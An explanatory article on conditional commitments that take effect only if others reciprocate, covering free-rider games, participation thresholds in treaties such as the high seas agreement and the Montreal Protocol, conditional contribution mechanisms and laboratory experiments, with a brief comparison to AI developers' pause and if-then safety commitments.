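# Conditional commitments that take effect only if others reciprocate

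## What a conditional commitment is

A conditional commitment is a promise to act, or to hold back, that takes effect only if others do something specified in return. Treaties commonly have this form. The United Nations agreement on marine life in the high seas, the two-thirds of the ocean outside national borders, bound no one until 120 days after 60 states had ratified it. Palau ratified first, in January 2024, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. Morocco and Sierra Leone took the number of ratifications past the threshold in September 2025, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025), so the rules did not bind Palau or any other state until 17 January 2026.

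A donor who offers to match gifts to a charity dollar for dollar makes a conditional commitment, since the donor owes nothing if nobody else gives. A company that says it would stop if its rivals stopped makes a looser commitment of the same kind. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the AI developer Anthropic wrote that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

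### The free-rider problem

In each of these promises, one party gives something up for a benefit that many share. Economists call such a benefit a public good if everyone enjoys it whether or not they contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists street lighting, lighthouses and clean air among the standard cases. Some public goods need resources, such as the money for a lighthouse, while others need restraint, such as polluting less than one otherwise would. Free-riding means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. A free rider reasons, "If the others produce the good, I get it for nothing. If they don't, my contribution alone won't produce it. Either way, I do better to keep my money."

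Take ten parties. Contributing costs the contributor 4, and each contribution gives every one of the ten, the contributor included, a benefit of 1. A party that contributes alone ends with 1 − 4 = −3, while the nine who did nothing gain 1 each. If all ten contribute, each receives 10, pays 4 and comes out 6 ahead. Yet whatever the others do, each party does better by staying out:

| Contributors among the other nine | 0 | 4 | 9 |
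|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| Payoff from staying out | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The gap is 3 in every column because a party that spends 4 gets back only 1 of the 10 units of benefit it creates. Ten parties who reason separately therefore all stay out and end with 0, although each would have gained 6 if all had contributed. Jang, Patel and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Co-Financing Agreements and Reciprocity*, state the same game in general form. With *n* parties, a benefit β to each party from each contribution and a cost γ to the contributor, the trap exists whenever β < γ < *n*β (here, 1 < 4 < 10). Each contribution is then a loss to the contributor (β < γ) but a gain to the group (γ < *n*β).

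Group size matters too, as David Hume saw in the 1730s. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes two neighbours who manage to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours don't manage it, since each "would lay the whole burden on others". A conditional commitment is a way to let each member of a large group know that the project depends on him, as it does in the two-person case.

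### The four parts

A complete conditional commitment specifies the act promised, the condition, who judges whether the condition is met, and what happens if it is not. In the ten-party case, one party could promise, "I will contribute if the other nine do. An auditor we all accept will count the contributions, and if any is missing, I will keep my 4."

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) imagine countries writing such promises into their own laws. Country A passes a bill to cut one tonne of carbon for every two tonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a bill to cut 8 billion tonnes if the worldwide total reaches 30 billion. These tonnages are invented and well above what the world really emits. The four offers add up to 34 billion, so every condition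 is met and all four bills become binding at once, without a treaty. Without D, the total would be only 26 billion, so B's and C's bills would not take effect, and A would have no cuts to match.

A party can make its promise conditional on others doing something different from what it promises to do. Heitzig (2025) reconstructs the package of concessions that seven governments agreed to at the 1978 Bonn summit, and finds that eight conditions would have been enough to produce it (*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*). For instance, France could have promised to cut tariffs if Germany raised its economic growth, and Germany could have promised to raise its growth if Britain cut tariffs.

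Precision is the harder requirement. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling notes that if a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can reliably measure whether it complied (Schelling, 1980). The parties may then have to base their agreement on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. An employer who cannot observe effort, for example, pays a commission on sales. The same problem affects conditions. If a pledge is to do more "if others make comparable efforts", those others cannot tell what would trigger it. Countries have attached few conditions to their climate pledges, and Heitzig and colleagues judge most of these too vague to have much effect.

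Who judges whether the condition has been met matters most when the facts are in dispute. The high seas treaty hardly needed a judge, because it required 60 ratifications, which are formal documents that states deposit in public. It is harder to establish whether a rival has stopped a secret project. Anthropic accordingly says that a credible pause must settle who adjudicates, as well as what triggers the pause and what lifts it. A party that judges its own condition can still decide at the last moment that the others have fallen short.

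If the condition fails, usually nothing happens. The donor keeps the money, or the treaty stays open for signature and binds no one. But a promise can also require a smaller act instead. In another example from Heitzig and colleagues, a country offers to cut its emissions by 20 per cent if the world average reaches 30 per cent, and by 40 per cent if the world average reaches 40. A well-drafted promise also covers what happens if the others start and later stop, usually through an escape clause, which releases a party from its commitment if others do not keep to a similar one.

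### What it is not

An unconditional commitment is a promise to act whatever others do. In the ten-party case, a party that makes one risks ending at −3, and each of the other nine still does better by 3 if it stays out. The promise may influence others by setting an example or by making the act easier for those who come later, but it does not make anyone's benefit depend on their own contribution.

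Threats are conditional as well. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Credible Commitments*, define a threat as a pledge to impose costs if an opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent acts in line with them. A threat burdens the party that made it when it fails, because that party must then carry it out, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. The apparent threat to withhold in "I will contribute only if you do" is credible because a self-interested party would have withheld anyway, which in the example saves it 3. The party is less certain to contribute once the others have, because staying out would then bring it 9 instead of 6.

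Reciprocity can also work over time without a promise. Tit-for-tat is the rule of cooperating at first and then copying whatever the other side did last. It requires a repeated game, and it responds to what the other side has already done. Suppose that the ten parties face their choice every year and that, under a harsher version of the rule, one defection ends all contributions for good. Staying in yields 6 a year. Defecting yields 9 once, since the others keep contributing until they notice, and 0 in every year after that. If a party gives next year a weight δ relative to this year, staying in is at least as good as defecting when 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, that is, when δ is at least one third. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes the general result for climate agreements, which is that the fear of a return to business as usual can sustain full cooperation, but only among parties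 who care enough about the future.

A conditional promise is not always distinct from a repeated game. In Schelling's example, two parties each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first, and because both foresee this, they may never agree. If they split the million into many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and the single promise becomes a repeated game. This works only when the parties have time and can divide the act into parts, so it doesn't help with a one-time decision.

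Contracts often contain conditional promises (I deliver if you pay), which a court can judge and enforce. This enforcement greatly helps the person making the promise. As Schelling put it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because nobody lends to a borrower they could never take to court. States have no comparable court above them. In Harstad's account, they are free to stay out of an agreement, and no world government can make them comply with one they have joined. Heitzig therefore presents "unilateral but mutually conditional commitments" as a third approach, for settings where strong enforcement is missing and the game does not repeat often enough. The approach still assumes that each promise binds the party that makes it. A country's own legislation might make its promise binding, and in many countries citizens could ask their supreme court to enforce it.

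Readers of AI policy are most likely to confuse conditional commitments with "if-then" safety commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it delays its work if they are not ready. In his main example, a developer may run a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon only if determined users cannot get that help from it and thieves are highly unlikely to defeat its security. The condition concerns the developer's own model, not what other developers do. A company must keep the commitment even if all its competitors race ahead, so the commitment does not reduce the free-rider problem.

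An if-then commitment also gives the developer a reason to avoid finding that the condition has been met. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the third version of that company's safety policy, reports this as one justification for the rewrite, because under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered costly measures or even a pause. The new version begins with measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need. The company says it will promote these measures but does not commit to adopting them alone, which moves the policy some way towards making its commitments conditional on what others do.

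### Attractions and worries

The most obvious benefit of a conditional commitment is protection against exploitation. If the promise works as written, a party that promises to contribute only if the other nine do can do no worse than 0, rather than −3. People also dislike being the "sucker" whose contributions others free-ride on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this aversion can stop them from contributing even when doing so would benefit them. Politicians face the same complaint publicly, and Heitzig and colleagues expect that legislators and campaigners will find ambitious climate action easier to propose when it is conditional.

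The promise's other attraction is that it gives everyone else a reason to join. Suppose nine parties have each promised to contribute if all ten do. The tenth can no longer collect 9 by staying out, because the nine promises would then lapse and it would get 0. If it joins, it gets 6. The tenth party is now pivotal, meaning that its choice decides whether the commitment takes effect, and it does better by contributing.

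The strength of that pull depends on how much the others stand to gain, which is less in real cases than in the example. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012), Underdal, Hovi and colleagues asked whether a conditional offer from one large emitter, such as the European Union, could bring others, such as the United States or China, to do more. They estimated that a cut by any of these emitters would lower the cost of cutting for the others, but apparently not by enough to change policy much.

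Conditional commitments have repeatedly raised two worries. The first is that if every party waits for the others to move, nobody acts, so even ten sincere promises can achieve nothing. The second is that a party that never meant to act can choose a condition it expects to fail, take credit for a generous offer, and later blame the others for its own inaction.

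## Promises that depend on each other

Suppose that Hume's two neighbours each promise, "I will help drain the meadow if you do." They both keep their word if both help, but also if both stay at home, because then neither condition is met. The promises therefore don't settle what happens. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes cases in which no outcome is consistent with both promises. For example, one player might promise to do whatever the other does, while the other promises to do the opposite, or two shops might each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50.

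### Promises about promises

The trouble arises because each action depends on the other, so Kalai and colleagues make each promise depend on the other promise instead. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer is aggressive with everyone, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with anyone else. Each lawyer needs to know only the other's type, not what the other will do, so every pairing leads to exactly one outcome. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one, because the other spouse's lawyer would then be aggressive too.

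Some US states have written a promise of this sort into law. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, a state promises to give all its votes in the electoral college, the body that formally elects the president, to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. As Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) note in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, the promise takes effect only when the states that have made it together hold at least 270 electors. The condition is that enough other states have passed the law, which anyone can check, not that they have already awarded their votes in the new way. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, cite the Compact to show that a set of one-sided conditional promises can be equivalent to a joint agreement.

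Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with a finite number of actions, there is a set of conditional promises that lets the players reach any feasible pair of average payoffs, as long as each gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Game theorists call such broad results "folk theorems". The best known concerns repeated games, but this one holds without repetition. Each player also remains free to play the original game without promising anything. The result extends to larger groups if the players who punish a defector can coordinate the punishment. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives conditions for a similar result when players hold private information that they can conditionally promise to reveal.

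But the theorem does not single out a good outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of draft contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one, which is unlikely unless they talk first. Bastianello and Ismail (2021) show in *Conditional strategy equilibrium* that if incompatible promises leave everybody with the worst payoff in the game, any outcome can be an equilibrium when there are four or more players, even one that every player would like to leave. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

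### Choosing the largest group

For public goods, a simple rule removes the ambiguity. Each player states the smallest number of contributors, including themselves, at which they will contribute. A referee then finds the largest group in which every member's condition is met, and everyone in that group contributes.

Take five players who will contribute if at least 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5 players contribute in total. The referee starts at a total of five and works down, counting how many players would accept each total, and stops at the first total that enough players accept:

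| Total number of contributors | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who accept that total | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Players who accept it if one of the last two refuses outright | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

All five players accept a total of five, so all five contribute. Three contributors or none would also be consistent with their promises, but the rule selects the largest group. If one of the last two players refuses outright, only four accept a total of five and only three accept a total of four, so neither total is reached. Three players accept a total of three, so those three contribute and the other player who wanted five does not.

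If player *i* requires at least *mᵢ* contributors, the number who contribute is the largest *k* for which at least *k* players have *mᵢ* ≤ *k*. The answer is always unique because every condition has the form "at least", and nobody can promise to do the opposite of the others. An extra contributor can therefore satisfy a condition but never break one.

The referee has to read all the promises together. All five players then contribute. If they instead wait to see others act, the player who requires two contributors waits for one other person to start, the players who require three wait for two others, and nobody contributes.

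### The binary mechanism

*The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) turns this rule into a procedure for groups that face the same decision repeatedly. "Binary" means that each player contributes fully or not at all. With *n* players, each sends a number from 1 to *n* + 1. Sending 1 is an unconditional offer to contribute, and sending *n* + 1 is a refusal, since there can never be that many contributors.

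Suppose each of the five players has 10 points, and contributing costs a player all 10 and pays 6 to every player. A lone contributor ends with 6, but if all five contribute, each ends with 30. In the example above, a player who required five contributors and now refuses ends with 28, the 10 they kept plus 18 from the three remaining contributions, which is 2 less than if they had contributed. If any of the first three players refuses, no group is large enough and everyone is left with 10. Every player therefore does better by leaving their offer in place.

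Even so, the group may never reach that outcome, because it is also an equilibrium for all five to refuse, since no player can then improve matters alone. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (2015), Reischmann shows that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it leaves every player at least as well off as no contributions would. To narrow down these equilibria, he looks at how players revise their messages between rounds.

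His main idea is the "unexploitable" message, which never makes its sender contribute in an outcome that is worse for them than the present one, whatever the others send next. For someone who already contributes, this means requiring at least as many contributors as there are now. Suppose that four players contribute, having sent 4, 4, 3 and 3, while the fifth refuses. Each contributor ends with 24. If the first player now sends 3 instead of 4, nothing changes immediately, but the second player can then leave without bringing down the group. The first player's 3 is exploitable because the second player's payoff would then rise from 24 to 28, while the first player's would fall to 18.

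In Reischmann's model, players switch only to messages that are unexploitable and are better responses, meaning that they would leave the player no worse off if nobody else changed anything. Suppose three of five players contribute, each having sent 3. They end with 18 each, and the two outsiders end with 28 each. Either outsider can offer to contribute if all five do. The offer has no effect until the other outsider makes it too, so making it alone leaves a player no worse off. Eventually both make it in the same round, and everyone ends with 30.

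Reischmann proves that under these dynamics, a group can settle on an outcome if and only if it meets two conditions. Everyone who values the good must be better off than with no contributions, and the outcome must be Pareto efficient, which means that no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Not everyone has to contribute. A group can settle on four players contributing and the fifth refusing, because the fifth ends with 34 and would lose 4 by joining. If each contribution paid only 4 points to every player, a group of five could settle with two free riders.

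The theorem assumes that benefits rise in proportion to contributions, that the same players meet repeatedly, and that they keep trying offers that leave them no worse off. Players do not need to know how much the others value the good, and nobody has to force them to take part. Not everyone has to be cautious, either. If three of the five players insist on full participation and the other two offer to contribute unconditionally, nobody gains by leaving.

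### Results in the laboratory

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested the procedure on 195 people, mostly students, in groups of five that played 20 rounds with the payoffs above. Some groups used it, while in others each player simply chose whether to contribute. In one version, everyone knew that all five benefited equally. In the other, each player had a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing from the public good, and knew only whether they themselves would benefit. The table gives average contribution rates in the last ten rounds and, for the second version, counts only players who benefited.

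| | Conditional mechanism | Ordinary voluntary contribution |
|---|---|---|
| All known to benefit equally | 93% (8 groups) | 60% (7 groups) |
| Benefits private, some get nothing | 81% (12 groups) | 53% (12 groups) |

The number of groups is small, but the gap is large and appears in both versions. Contributions began at similar levels under both procedures, but voluntary contributions then declined, as they usually do in such experiments, while contributions under the mechanism did not. When everyone knew the payoffs, every outcome of the mechanism in the last four rounds was efficient. With private benefits, about three quarters of outcomes were efficient, and contributions fell sharply at the very end, when some players tried to free-ride on an arrangement that needed their participation and it collapsed.

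The theory predicted the outcomes better than it predicted the players' behaviour. Of the 20 groups that used the mechanism, 14 settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. Yet only about half of the messages were unexploitable better responses, and players hardly learned to send more of them. The mechanism therefore seems to work even when players often don't behave as the theory predicts.

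Gürdal and colleagues tested a cruder promise, which took effect only if everybody agreed. They put 96 students into groups of four for ten rounds and gave each student 20 points a round. Each point contributed gave every member 0.4 points. Before each round, the students said whether they consented to a common contribution and how many points they would contribute if the agreement failed. The agreement committed everyone to contribute all 20 points in half the groups and 10 points in the other half.

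Groups offered the full commitment reached agreement in 93 of 120 cases, while those offered the half commitment did so in only 56. Players offered the half commitment still consented 81 per cent of the time on average, but one refusal in a group of four was enough to block an agreement. Some of those who refused gave more than 10 points themselves, which Gürdal and colleagues think was a signal that the group could do better. These larger contributions faded after about seven rounds. Under the binary mechanism, a dissatisfied player could have made a more demanding offer, but here players could only accept or refuse. The experiment shows that the content of a conditional promise matters, but it had no groups that used ordinary voluntary contribution, so it does not show how much the promise itself adds.

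### Larger and more varied promises

Most real contributions can vary in size, so the obvious extension is to let each player say, "I will give this much if the total reaches that much." Reischmann shows how a group can then get stuck at low contributions. Suppose five players each promise 1 point if the total reaches 5. All of them would be better off if everyone gave 10. But a player who offers 2 points gives more than the others, and one who switches to "10 points if the total reaches 50" breaks the existing agreement until the others follow.

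Letting each player make two offers at once solves this problem. One offer keeps the present agreement in place (contribute 1 point if the total is 5), and the other proposes a better one (contribute 10 points if the total is 50). With two offers each, the efficiency result holds for contributions of any size. The thesis also covers benefits that do not rise in proportion to contributions. In that case, if there are outcomes where no subgroup could do better by contributing on its own, the group can settle only on one of those.

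In 2022 Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos published a version of the mechanism that they called "the general case". Oechssler (2026) concedes in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* that it was "not general at all", since it still assumed proportional benefits. His new draft covers any game in which the business-as-usual equilibrium is worse for the players than some other outcome and nobody is ever hurt when others contribute more. Overfishing and burden-sharing in NATO qualify. An offer can also have several parts, so a country could promise emission cuts, money for an adaptation fund and a ban on deforestation in a single package.

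In each round, every player again makes two offers. A computer randomly picks one of the combinations of actions that satisfy at least one offer from every player. If there are none, business as usual continues. The computer then replaces each player's offers with a promise to repeat their action from this round if the others do at least as much as they did in this round. The players see only these rewritten offers before the next round. Each player can therefore use one offer to protect the current agreement and the other to try for more.

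Oechssler proves that groups can settle only on efficient outcomes. The proof assumes that players treat the rewritten offers as a forecast of what others will do next, even though the others can still change them, and he calls this assumption crucial. He also warns that the process may be slow. He reports that Casari and colleagues found in 2025 that the mechanism works with up to 15 players. A fundraiser for Ukraine raised more than €60,000 with a variant in which each person promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised as much.

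Heitzig and colleagues modelled their proposal for mutually conditional climate laws on the Interstate Compact. They entered it in a competition based on a simulated climate negotiation, in which learning programs represented the regions of the world. Every five simulated years, each region made offers about emission cuts, consumption and tariffs that depended on global averages. Heitzig and colleagues call the results promising but "mixed and somewhat inconclusive", and chose not to use them as evidence.

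Part of the problem also appeared in a much simpler game with two regions. Without an agreement, the regions earned a total of 1.442, and the best possible total was 1.496. They could have reached the best total if each had promised to cut emissions by 60 per cent on condition that the average cut was 60 per cent. The programs earned about 1.47, roughly halfway between the two totals. Heitzig and colleagues blame the organisers' learning method, because simpler learning rules had found the optimum quickly in earlier work. The programs also sometimes cut emissions by more than was worthwhile. When each further cut costs more than the last, the largest set of actions that fits everyone's promises can be too large. Letting each region rank its own offers helped somewhat, but only when there were few regions.

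### If the promises do not bind

In both laboratory experiments, a computer moved the points as soon as it had matched the messages. If players had to hand over the points themselves, the original dilemma would return. Suppose all five players have promised to contribute if everyone does, the referee announces five contributors, and each must then hand over 10 points. If the others pay, a player who keeps the money ends with 34 instead of 30. Refusing at this stage no longer releases the other four from their promises, as it would have when the players sent their messages. A player who pays while the other four default ends with 6, so the unexploitable message no longer protects its sender.

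An experiment by Alt, Gallier and Kesternich suggests that people respond to this difference. In their game, groups set their own minimum contributions, which were meant to ratchet contributions upwards. Binding minimums made the ratchet more effective, while non-binding ones did not increase cooperation. When some participants gave less than the minimum, even those who had initially cooperated began to give less. The game differs from the mechanisms described above, but they would be vulnerable to the same decline in cooperation if players could default.

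The parties must also be able to read each other's promises to match them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring parties to reveal their commitment strategies may be impractical. A parliament already publishes its laws, but a negotiator may not want to disclose the least they would accept.

Oechssler suggests national laws, refundable deposits and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) as ways to make promises bind. These work better for single acts, such as a program releasing a deposit or a state appointing its electors every four years, than for cutting a country's emissions, which takes years of decisions by many firms and households. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, but they write that if the national laws turned out to bind only weakly, countries might need monitoring and sanctions,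 "as in any form of treaty".

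## Participation thresholds in treaties

Governments used treaties to match conditional promises long before anyone designed a mechanism for it. A government that ratifies a treaty formally consents to obey it and deposits the ratification document with a depositary, usually the United Nations or a government, which keeps count. The treaty's entry-into-force clause sets a participation threshold, the number or share of parties that must join before the treaty binds anyone. Until that threshold is met, each ratification is a conditional promise. Unlike players in the binary mechanism, who each chose their own number, treaty negotiators agree on one threshold for everybody, and the depositary only has to announce when the count reaches it.

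The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a participation threshold, which UNEP's *Article 16* reproduces. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it, they represented at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986, and the parent convention on the ozone layer had met its own conditions. If these conditions were not met by then, the treaty would take effect 90 days after they were. A ratification by a regional organisation such as the European Community did not count in addition to those of its member states. Any state that ratified after the treaty took effect became a party 90 days later, and its promise was unconditional in practice because others had already met the threshold.

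Nearly all environmental treaties have a participation threshold. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a survey that found only a negligible number without one.

### Five members or ten

Suppose the ten parties draft a treaty that obliges its members to contribute once five have ratified it. Each contribution costs the contributor 4 and gives every party 1.

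If four have ratified, the fifth party is pivotal. It gets 0 if it refuses, because the treaty then binds nobody, and 5 − 4 = 1 if it joins. The same holds for each of the other four, since the total would be only four if any one of them stayed out. A sixth party is not pivotal. It gets 5 outside the treaty and only 6 − 4 = 2 inside, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has five members who gain 1 each and five outsiders who gain 5 each.

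If the treaty takes effect only when all ten parties join, nobody can free-ride. Each party gains 6 if the treaty takes effect, but any one of them can block it.

| Threshold | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to each member | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Gain to each outsider | 5 | 8 | no outsiders |
| Total gain to all ten | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| Refusals the treaty can survive | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Ratifying is safe at any of these thresholds, but not urgent. If a treaty needs five ratifications, a party that expects fewer than four others to ratify gets 0 whatever it does, so a treaty that nobody ratifies is also an equilibrium. If the treaty does take effect, every party would rather be one of the five outsiders. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, work out what happens if the parties decide in turn and cannot change their minds. The first five refuse because they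 can see that the treaty will then need all of the last five, who will join. Real treaties have no last turn. A government can always ratify later, so parties can wait a long time for others to go first.

A threshold of ten removes the incentive to stay out only if the parties would really let the treaty fail. If nine have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine could draw up a new treaty among themselves and gain 5 each instead of 0. If the tenth party expects them to do that, it will refuse and gain 9. It may also demand payment for signing. Its signature is worth 6 to each of the other nine, or 54 altogether, so they can afford to pay a great deal for it.

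### Why parties may settle for less than everyone

Much of the theory of environmental treaties starts from a pessimistic result that the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994. Suppose there is no threshold clause, and the members of a coalition do whatever is best for them jointly, contributing only if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile. In McEvoy and Stranlund's account, the only stable coalition is then the smallest one whose members do no worse than without it. If a contribution costs *c* and gives everyone *b*, its size is *c*/*b*, rounded up to a whole number. In the ten-party case that is four members, who just break even. If contributing cost 8, the coalition would have eight members, although even full cooperation would earn each party only 2. If contributing cost 2, the coalition would have two members, although all ten could have gained 8 each. Coalitions are therefore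 smaller when there is more to gain from cooperation. Harstad notes that in another common version of the model, at most three countries take part.

A threshold clause improves on this by committing the members to stop at a higher number than they otherwise would. The threshold a party prefers depends on whether it expects to be a member once the treaty is in force. A party that has no idea whether it will be a member puts its chance at *s*/10 under a threshold of *s*. It will receive *s* whether or not it is a member and expects to lose 4 × *s*/10, which leaves 0.6*s*. That is highest when *s* is ten, so it votes for ten. A party that is confident of staying outside would prefer a threshold of nine, which would bring it 9.

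Even such a party has no reason to oppose having a threshold, because it gains from whatever the members do, and without a threshold they may do little. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, use this to explain why all countries in a negotiation often accept a minimum participation rule even when some do not intend to sign. In their model, countries agree unanimously on the threshold before deciding whether to join, and the resulting treaty can include only some of them.

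Negotiators also have reasons unrelated to free-riding to set the threshold below ten. Some parties may not gain from the treaty. If one of the ten values each contribution at only 0.3, full participation leaves it with 3 − 4 = −1, and it will veto a treaty that needs everyone. Others may want to join but fail to, because a government falls or a parliament rejects the treaty over an unrelated quarrel. If each party has an independent 5 per cent chance of this, a threshold of ten is met about 60 per cent of the time. A threshold of nine would be met 91 per cent of the time if every party that could ratify did. But the lower threshold also gives one party an incentive to stay out, so the negotiators are trading one risk against the other.

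Finally, additional contributions may stop producing benefits before every party has joined. If contributions beyond the sixth achieve nothing, six members gain 2 each and the four outsiders gain 6 each, for a total of 36. With ten members, each still receives 6 and gives up 4, so the total falls to 20.

In *Creating a good atmosphere*, an early analysis of ratification levels for a climate treaty, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best threshold is reasonably robust to changes in these circumstances, which makes it easier to find. They also found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects, contrary to Hume's pessimism about a thousand neighbours.

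### Groups that choose their own threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested whether people choose the threshold that theory recommends. They put 72 people into groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, players first voted on a threshold from one to six while watching how the others were voting, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. They then decided one by one whether to join, with a running count on the screen so everyone could see whether their decision was pivotal.

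Each player in a group of six had 10 experimental dollars. A contribution cost all 10 and paid every player 4.50 on average. In half the groups, every contribution paid this amount, so full participation was best and brought each player an average of 27. In the other half, contributions beyond the third paid nothing. The best outcome was then a coalition of three, whose members ended with about 13.50 while the outsiders ended with about 23.50.

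| | Best coalition: all six | Best coalition: three |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played, all groups together | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in which the group chose the best threshold | 86 | 59 |
| Rounds in which that coalition then formed | 82 | 28 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |
| Share if nobody had ever contributed | 37% | 54% |

Players were willing to accept a threshold that bound everyone. Even when three members were enough, about a quarter of the rounds ended with a threshold of six. In groups with equal payoffs, a member of the six-player coalition earned 13.50, the same as a member of the three-player one. Requiring all six therefore earned the members nothing extra and only prevented anyone else from earning more than the members.

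Pivotal players refused to join strikingly often. Groups chose a threshold of three 59 times, and the coalition failed in 31 of those cases. In 18 of the failures, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to aversion to inequality. A player who dislikes inequality hopes to be an outsider, but would rather have no coalition than be a member who earns less than the outsiders. Another possible reason is that groups stayed together for all 20 rounds, so a player who blocked one coalition might have been teaching the others to join first next time. The sample was also smaller than the number of rounds suggests, with only six groups in each column.

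McEvoy and Stranlund's experiment makes the teaching explanation less likely, because they reshuffled the groups of ten every round. They used fixed thresholds and the same kind of payoffs as in the ten-party example, and varied how much more an outsider earned than a member. Purely self-interested players would have formed a coalition every time. The table shows how often the actual players formed one, out of 52 attempts in each case.

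| | Outsiders earn 7 more | Outsiders earn 15 more |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 in 10 | 96% | 75% |
| Threshold of 6 in 10 | 87% | 62% |

In the worst case, a player earned 11 as a member of a six-player coalition and 8 if the coalition failed, so blocking it reduced the blocker's earnings by 3. Outsiders would have earned 26 if it had formed. McEvoy and Stranlund expected coalitions to form more often under a higher threshold, since it leaves fewer free riders to resent, but formation rates fell slightly, perhaps because a larger group is harder to assemble. The sessions took place at two universities, which slightly weakens the comparison.

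Gerber and colleagues tested whether a lower threshold makes agreement easier. They put people in groups of four under one of three rules. An agreement needed all four members, needed any three, or needed all four at first and three if that failed. If all four joined, each ended with 1.6 times their starting money. If three joined, the members ended with 1.2 times theirs and the outsider with 2.2 times. Requiring only three did not produce more agreements than requiring all four, and groups earned most when the rule required all four, either throughout or at first. The fallback corresponds to the new treaty among the remaining parties that might have undermined the threshold of ten, but it did little harm in this experiment.

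A fair number of groups settled for three members and let the fourth free-ride. Gerber and colleagues take this as evidence against widespread inequality aversion, which fits poorly with the other experiments. The results are more consistent in showing that small groups manage unanimity well when everyone stands to gain from it. They are less informative about 190 states, some of which may not want the treaty.

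### Montreal and its trade ban

The Montreal Protocol met its conditions in time to take effect on the first possible date. Gilligan (2004) counts 29 states and the European Community as its original members, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined, although by the logic of the ten-party example, the many countries outside at the start should have stayed out.

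The treaty's trade restrictions help explain this. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and further restrictions followed. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes the ban as creating a tipping point, a level of membership above which joining becomes the better choice for every non-member.

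Suppose that members in the ten-party example stop trading with outsiders, and that both sides lose 1 for each trading partner they lose. An outsider now gains 1 from each member's contribution and loses 1 in trade with the same member, so it ends with 0 however many join. With seven members, each member also ends with 0, because it gains 7 from contributions, spends 4 on its own and loses 3 in trade. After that, joining is better than staying out, because the eighth member gets 2, the ninth gets 4 and the tenth gets 6. A party that joined alone would lose 12, so no party wants to join first. A threshold of seven solves that problem, since neither the contributions nor the trade ban begins until seven have ratified, and the seventh can foresee that the rest will follow.

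The threshold gets the parties to the tipping point, and the trade ban brings in the others. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Montreal's negotiators set the threshold with the tipping point in mind, and that a 2015 study by Wagner found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt. Cheaper substitutes for CFCs also helped, so the ban was not the only cause.

In an experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg let players vote on whether to tie trade to a public good. Groups tried to link the two less often when this required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when a single vote was enough, but they coordinated successfully more often and did better overall.

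### How Kyoto came to depend on Russia

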